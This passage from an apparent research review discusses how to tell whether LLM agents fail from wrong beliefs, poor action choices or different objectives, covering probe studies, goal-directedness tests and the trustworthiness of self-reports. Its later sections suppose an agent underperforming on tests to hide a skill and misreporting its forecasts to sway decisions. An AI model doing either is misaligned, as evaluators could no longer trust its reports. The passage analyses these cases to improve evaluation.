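The failed instruction is weak evidence, because it told the models to do what they already said they were doing. The tool provides better evidence. Once the models had a way to find uncertain candidates, those that expressed a stronger intention to explore did explore more, which would be surprising if that intention had no bearing on their choices. The effect of removing the table is harder to interpret, because Akke and colleagues also switched off the tool's manual filters, so the choice depended more on the statistics.

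More exploration also didn't clearly improve results. Removing the table helped on some datasets and hurt on others, with no reliable difference overall. Staying close to familiar candidates may therefore have hurt the models' results only slightly on these tasks. The experiment shows a gap between what the models intended and what they did, but not how much of their shortfall came from that gap.

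An earlier experiment had found a similar gap on a simpler task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 2 27B to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to calculate a score for each button, with a bonus for buttons it had rarely tried, and then act on the scores. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When it did, it still pressed that button only 21% of the time, and it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

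This is more direct evidence of policy error than the written diagnoses in STOCKTAKE, because the calculation identifies an action, which a written diagnosis does not. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the standard algorithm. Evidently, it could choose well among buttons it knew, and lost most of its reward by not trying the rest.

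### Looking inside the network

A model's written output may not include everything it has inferred, so researchers also look for beliefs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They usually fit a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict some fact, such as an opponent's strategy.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to measure what three open-weight models believed about their opponents' hidden strategies or cards in games. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of five comparisons. For a repeated game with two actions, they also calculated what the models would have earned by responding optimally to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy. This was more than the models actually earned in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of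 the possible improvement over random play.

The 95% shows that much of the models' loss was avoidable, because a player could have done better by counting the opponent's moves and responding sensibly. It doesn't show that the models believed what the probes found. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the correct answers, and a formula of the same kind, given only the raw game information in the prompt, estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well, because the opponent's past moves largely reveal it. For harder facts, such as the equilibrium of a game, such a formula did little better than chance while the probe did much better, so the network had computed something itself.

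Other evidence for policy error doesn't depend on the probe. The models would also have earned more by responding optimally to their own stated beliefs. The payoffs were random, so in about half of the games one action was better whatever the opponent did, and a player needed no belief about the opponent to choose it. The models often chose wrongly because they favoured whichever action was labelled "A". An evaluator can easily detect this sort of error by swapping the labels.

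Adding the probe's estimates to the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues could test the newer GPT-5.4 mini only through its stated beliefs. For that model, the gap had largely closed in games with two actions but not in games with three.

*Represented but Not Used* probes for the values of actions instead of beliefs about the world. In one task, three models must cross a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The probe predicts which move leaves the shortest route to the goal on the map the agent has seen so far, so it doesn't use hidden information. The agent chose badly while the probe was right on 34% to 58% of moves, depending on the model, and the opposite happened on less than 2%. In simulated web shopping, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the agent was right in 8% to 13%.

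A probe that is right more often than the agent may be finding information that the agent never uses. The paper therefore also changes the activations during the task. Pushing them in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. It worked better to push them in a direction learned from how activations normally change when an action becomes more valuable. This raised the smallest model's success rate on the grid from 14% to 30%, and the other two models' rates from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%.

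With only 100 maps per model, the last two gains could be partly luck. The controller also replaced moves into known walls with the probe's best legal move, which could account for some of the improvement. Because the probe had learned from correct answers on 1,200 other maps, it also supplied some outside information. The gains show that better choices were available to the models, but not that the models had already computed them.

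*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares probe results with more demanding alternatives than shuffled or random beliefs. Its models read sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, for which the correct beliefs are known. Probes recovered these beliefs better than shuffled or random ones, but a model could also do well on that comparison by tracking only which symbol is likely to come next. In one process, the two explanations are mathematically equivalent for any linear probe, so no linear probe could distinguish them.

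### A split based on inferred beliefs and values

Okcu and colleagues use a probe to infer an agent's beliefs and use its choices to infer its values. They ask how much better the agent could have done, by those values, if it had known the true state. They divide this loss exactly into two parts. The belief-action gap is the loss from not taking the best action under the inferred belief, and the rest is the value of learning the state.

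| | Total loss | Belief-action gap | Value of learning the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

The second part can't be EVPI in this task, though it resembles it. The agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, sees the entire grid, including its own position, and the result of every move is certain. A perfect agent would have nothing left to learn, so the true EVPI is zero. The 0.314 must come from uncertainty inside the model or from an imprecise probe. The probe could well be the source, because on states it hadn't trained on, it located the agent exactly in only 13% of cases after the model had reasoned.

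This split also can't detect objective error, because the method infers the agent's values from its behavior. If an agent consistently heads for the wrong cell, the method may infer that it values that cell and find no gap. Okcu and colleagues state that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

### Cannot or will not

To look for objective error, an evaluator has to compare what an agent does with what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues do this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%.

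Taking more measurements greatly reduces errors. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, an agent that measures each once will think the shorter one is taller about a third of the time. If it measures each 16 times, this falls to about 4%.

Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height. They used the errors it made there to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the full task. The model's goal-directedness is then

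(actual result − random result) / (simulated result − random result).

If random towers average 14 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm, the score is 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully, so this measure differs from a shortfall against a clairvoyant or even against the same-information optimum.

All eight models, which dated from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and longer prompts did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of the simulated result.

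The conclusion that the models lacked motivation rather than ability depends on several assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues discuss. A model may measure and build well but be unable to plan how to combine the two steps. It may also be following another objective learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. And an encouraging prompt can convey information as well as motivation, since it suggests that accuracy is worth the extra steps.

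An agent that can't do something and one that won't should respond differently to some changes.

| Change | Agent that cannot | Agent that will not |
|---|---|---|
| Reward good results more | Little improvement | Improvement, if it wants the reward |
| Supply a tool for the difficult step | Improvement | Possibly none, because it may not use the tool |
| Test the skill separately | Still fails | Succeeds, if it has no reason to hide the skill |

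These signs suggest that Akke and colleagues' models are mostly unable to explore well, since a tool helped and an instruction did not. The block builders are a mixed case. None of the signs is conclusive. An agent that also underperforms on the separate tests would appear to lack the skill, and it would then get the highest score under Everitt and colleagues' method for fully using the little skill it seemed to have. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because each row relies on an assumption about what the agent wants.

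An evaluator could ask the shop agent that orders only 20 units what a shopkeeper interested only in profit should order. If the agent answers 60 but continues to order 20, it can do the calculation. It may have a different objective, such as avoiding waste, or it may fail to apply what it knows, as Gemma did with the buttons. The evaluator could help separate these explanations by ensuring that leftovers aren't wasted, for example by having the supplier take them back without a refund. Profits would stay the same, but an agent that dislikes throwing goods away would have a reason to order more.

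### Whether to believe what an agent says

Most of these methods rely at some point on the agent's written account of its beliefs, which can be incomplete. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and forced it to choose, they found that its preferred action typically settled about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice explicitly, the preference had settled before that statement, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

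The text still affects the decision. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it, even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice. Asking an agent to state its beliefs during a task may therefore change what it does. Sun and colleagues avoid this by asking in a separate conversation, but the agent may then state beliefs that it didn't use in the task.

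An agent may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose an evaluator uses the Brier score to grade the shop agent's reported probability q of a busy day (demand of 60 or more). If the agent's true belief is p, reporting q instead adds (q − p)² to its expected penalty, so an agent that cares only about the score reports p. But suppose the agent dislikes waste, and the owner places smaller orders when the agent reports a lower probability. If the agent gains 0.4 per unit reduction in q, its best report is p − 0.2.

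With a true belief of 0.5, the agent reports 0.3, as the agent with the mistaken beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would. The evaluator would therefore record the same forecasting error of 40 for both, although the first agent forecasts perfectly and has the wrong objective.

None of these experiments gave the models a reason to deceive the evaluator about their beliefs, so the results are little evidence of how often models with such a reason would do so. Probes don't depend on an agent's honesty, but they may find information that the agent doesn't act on. An evaluator can also ask for the same forecast under different consequences. The probability of a busy day shouldn't depend on whether the owner or the supplier pays for unsold stock, so an agent whose answer changes with who pays is reporting something other than its belief.
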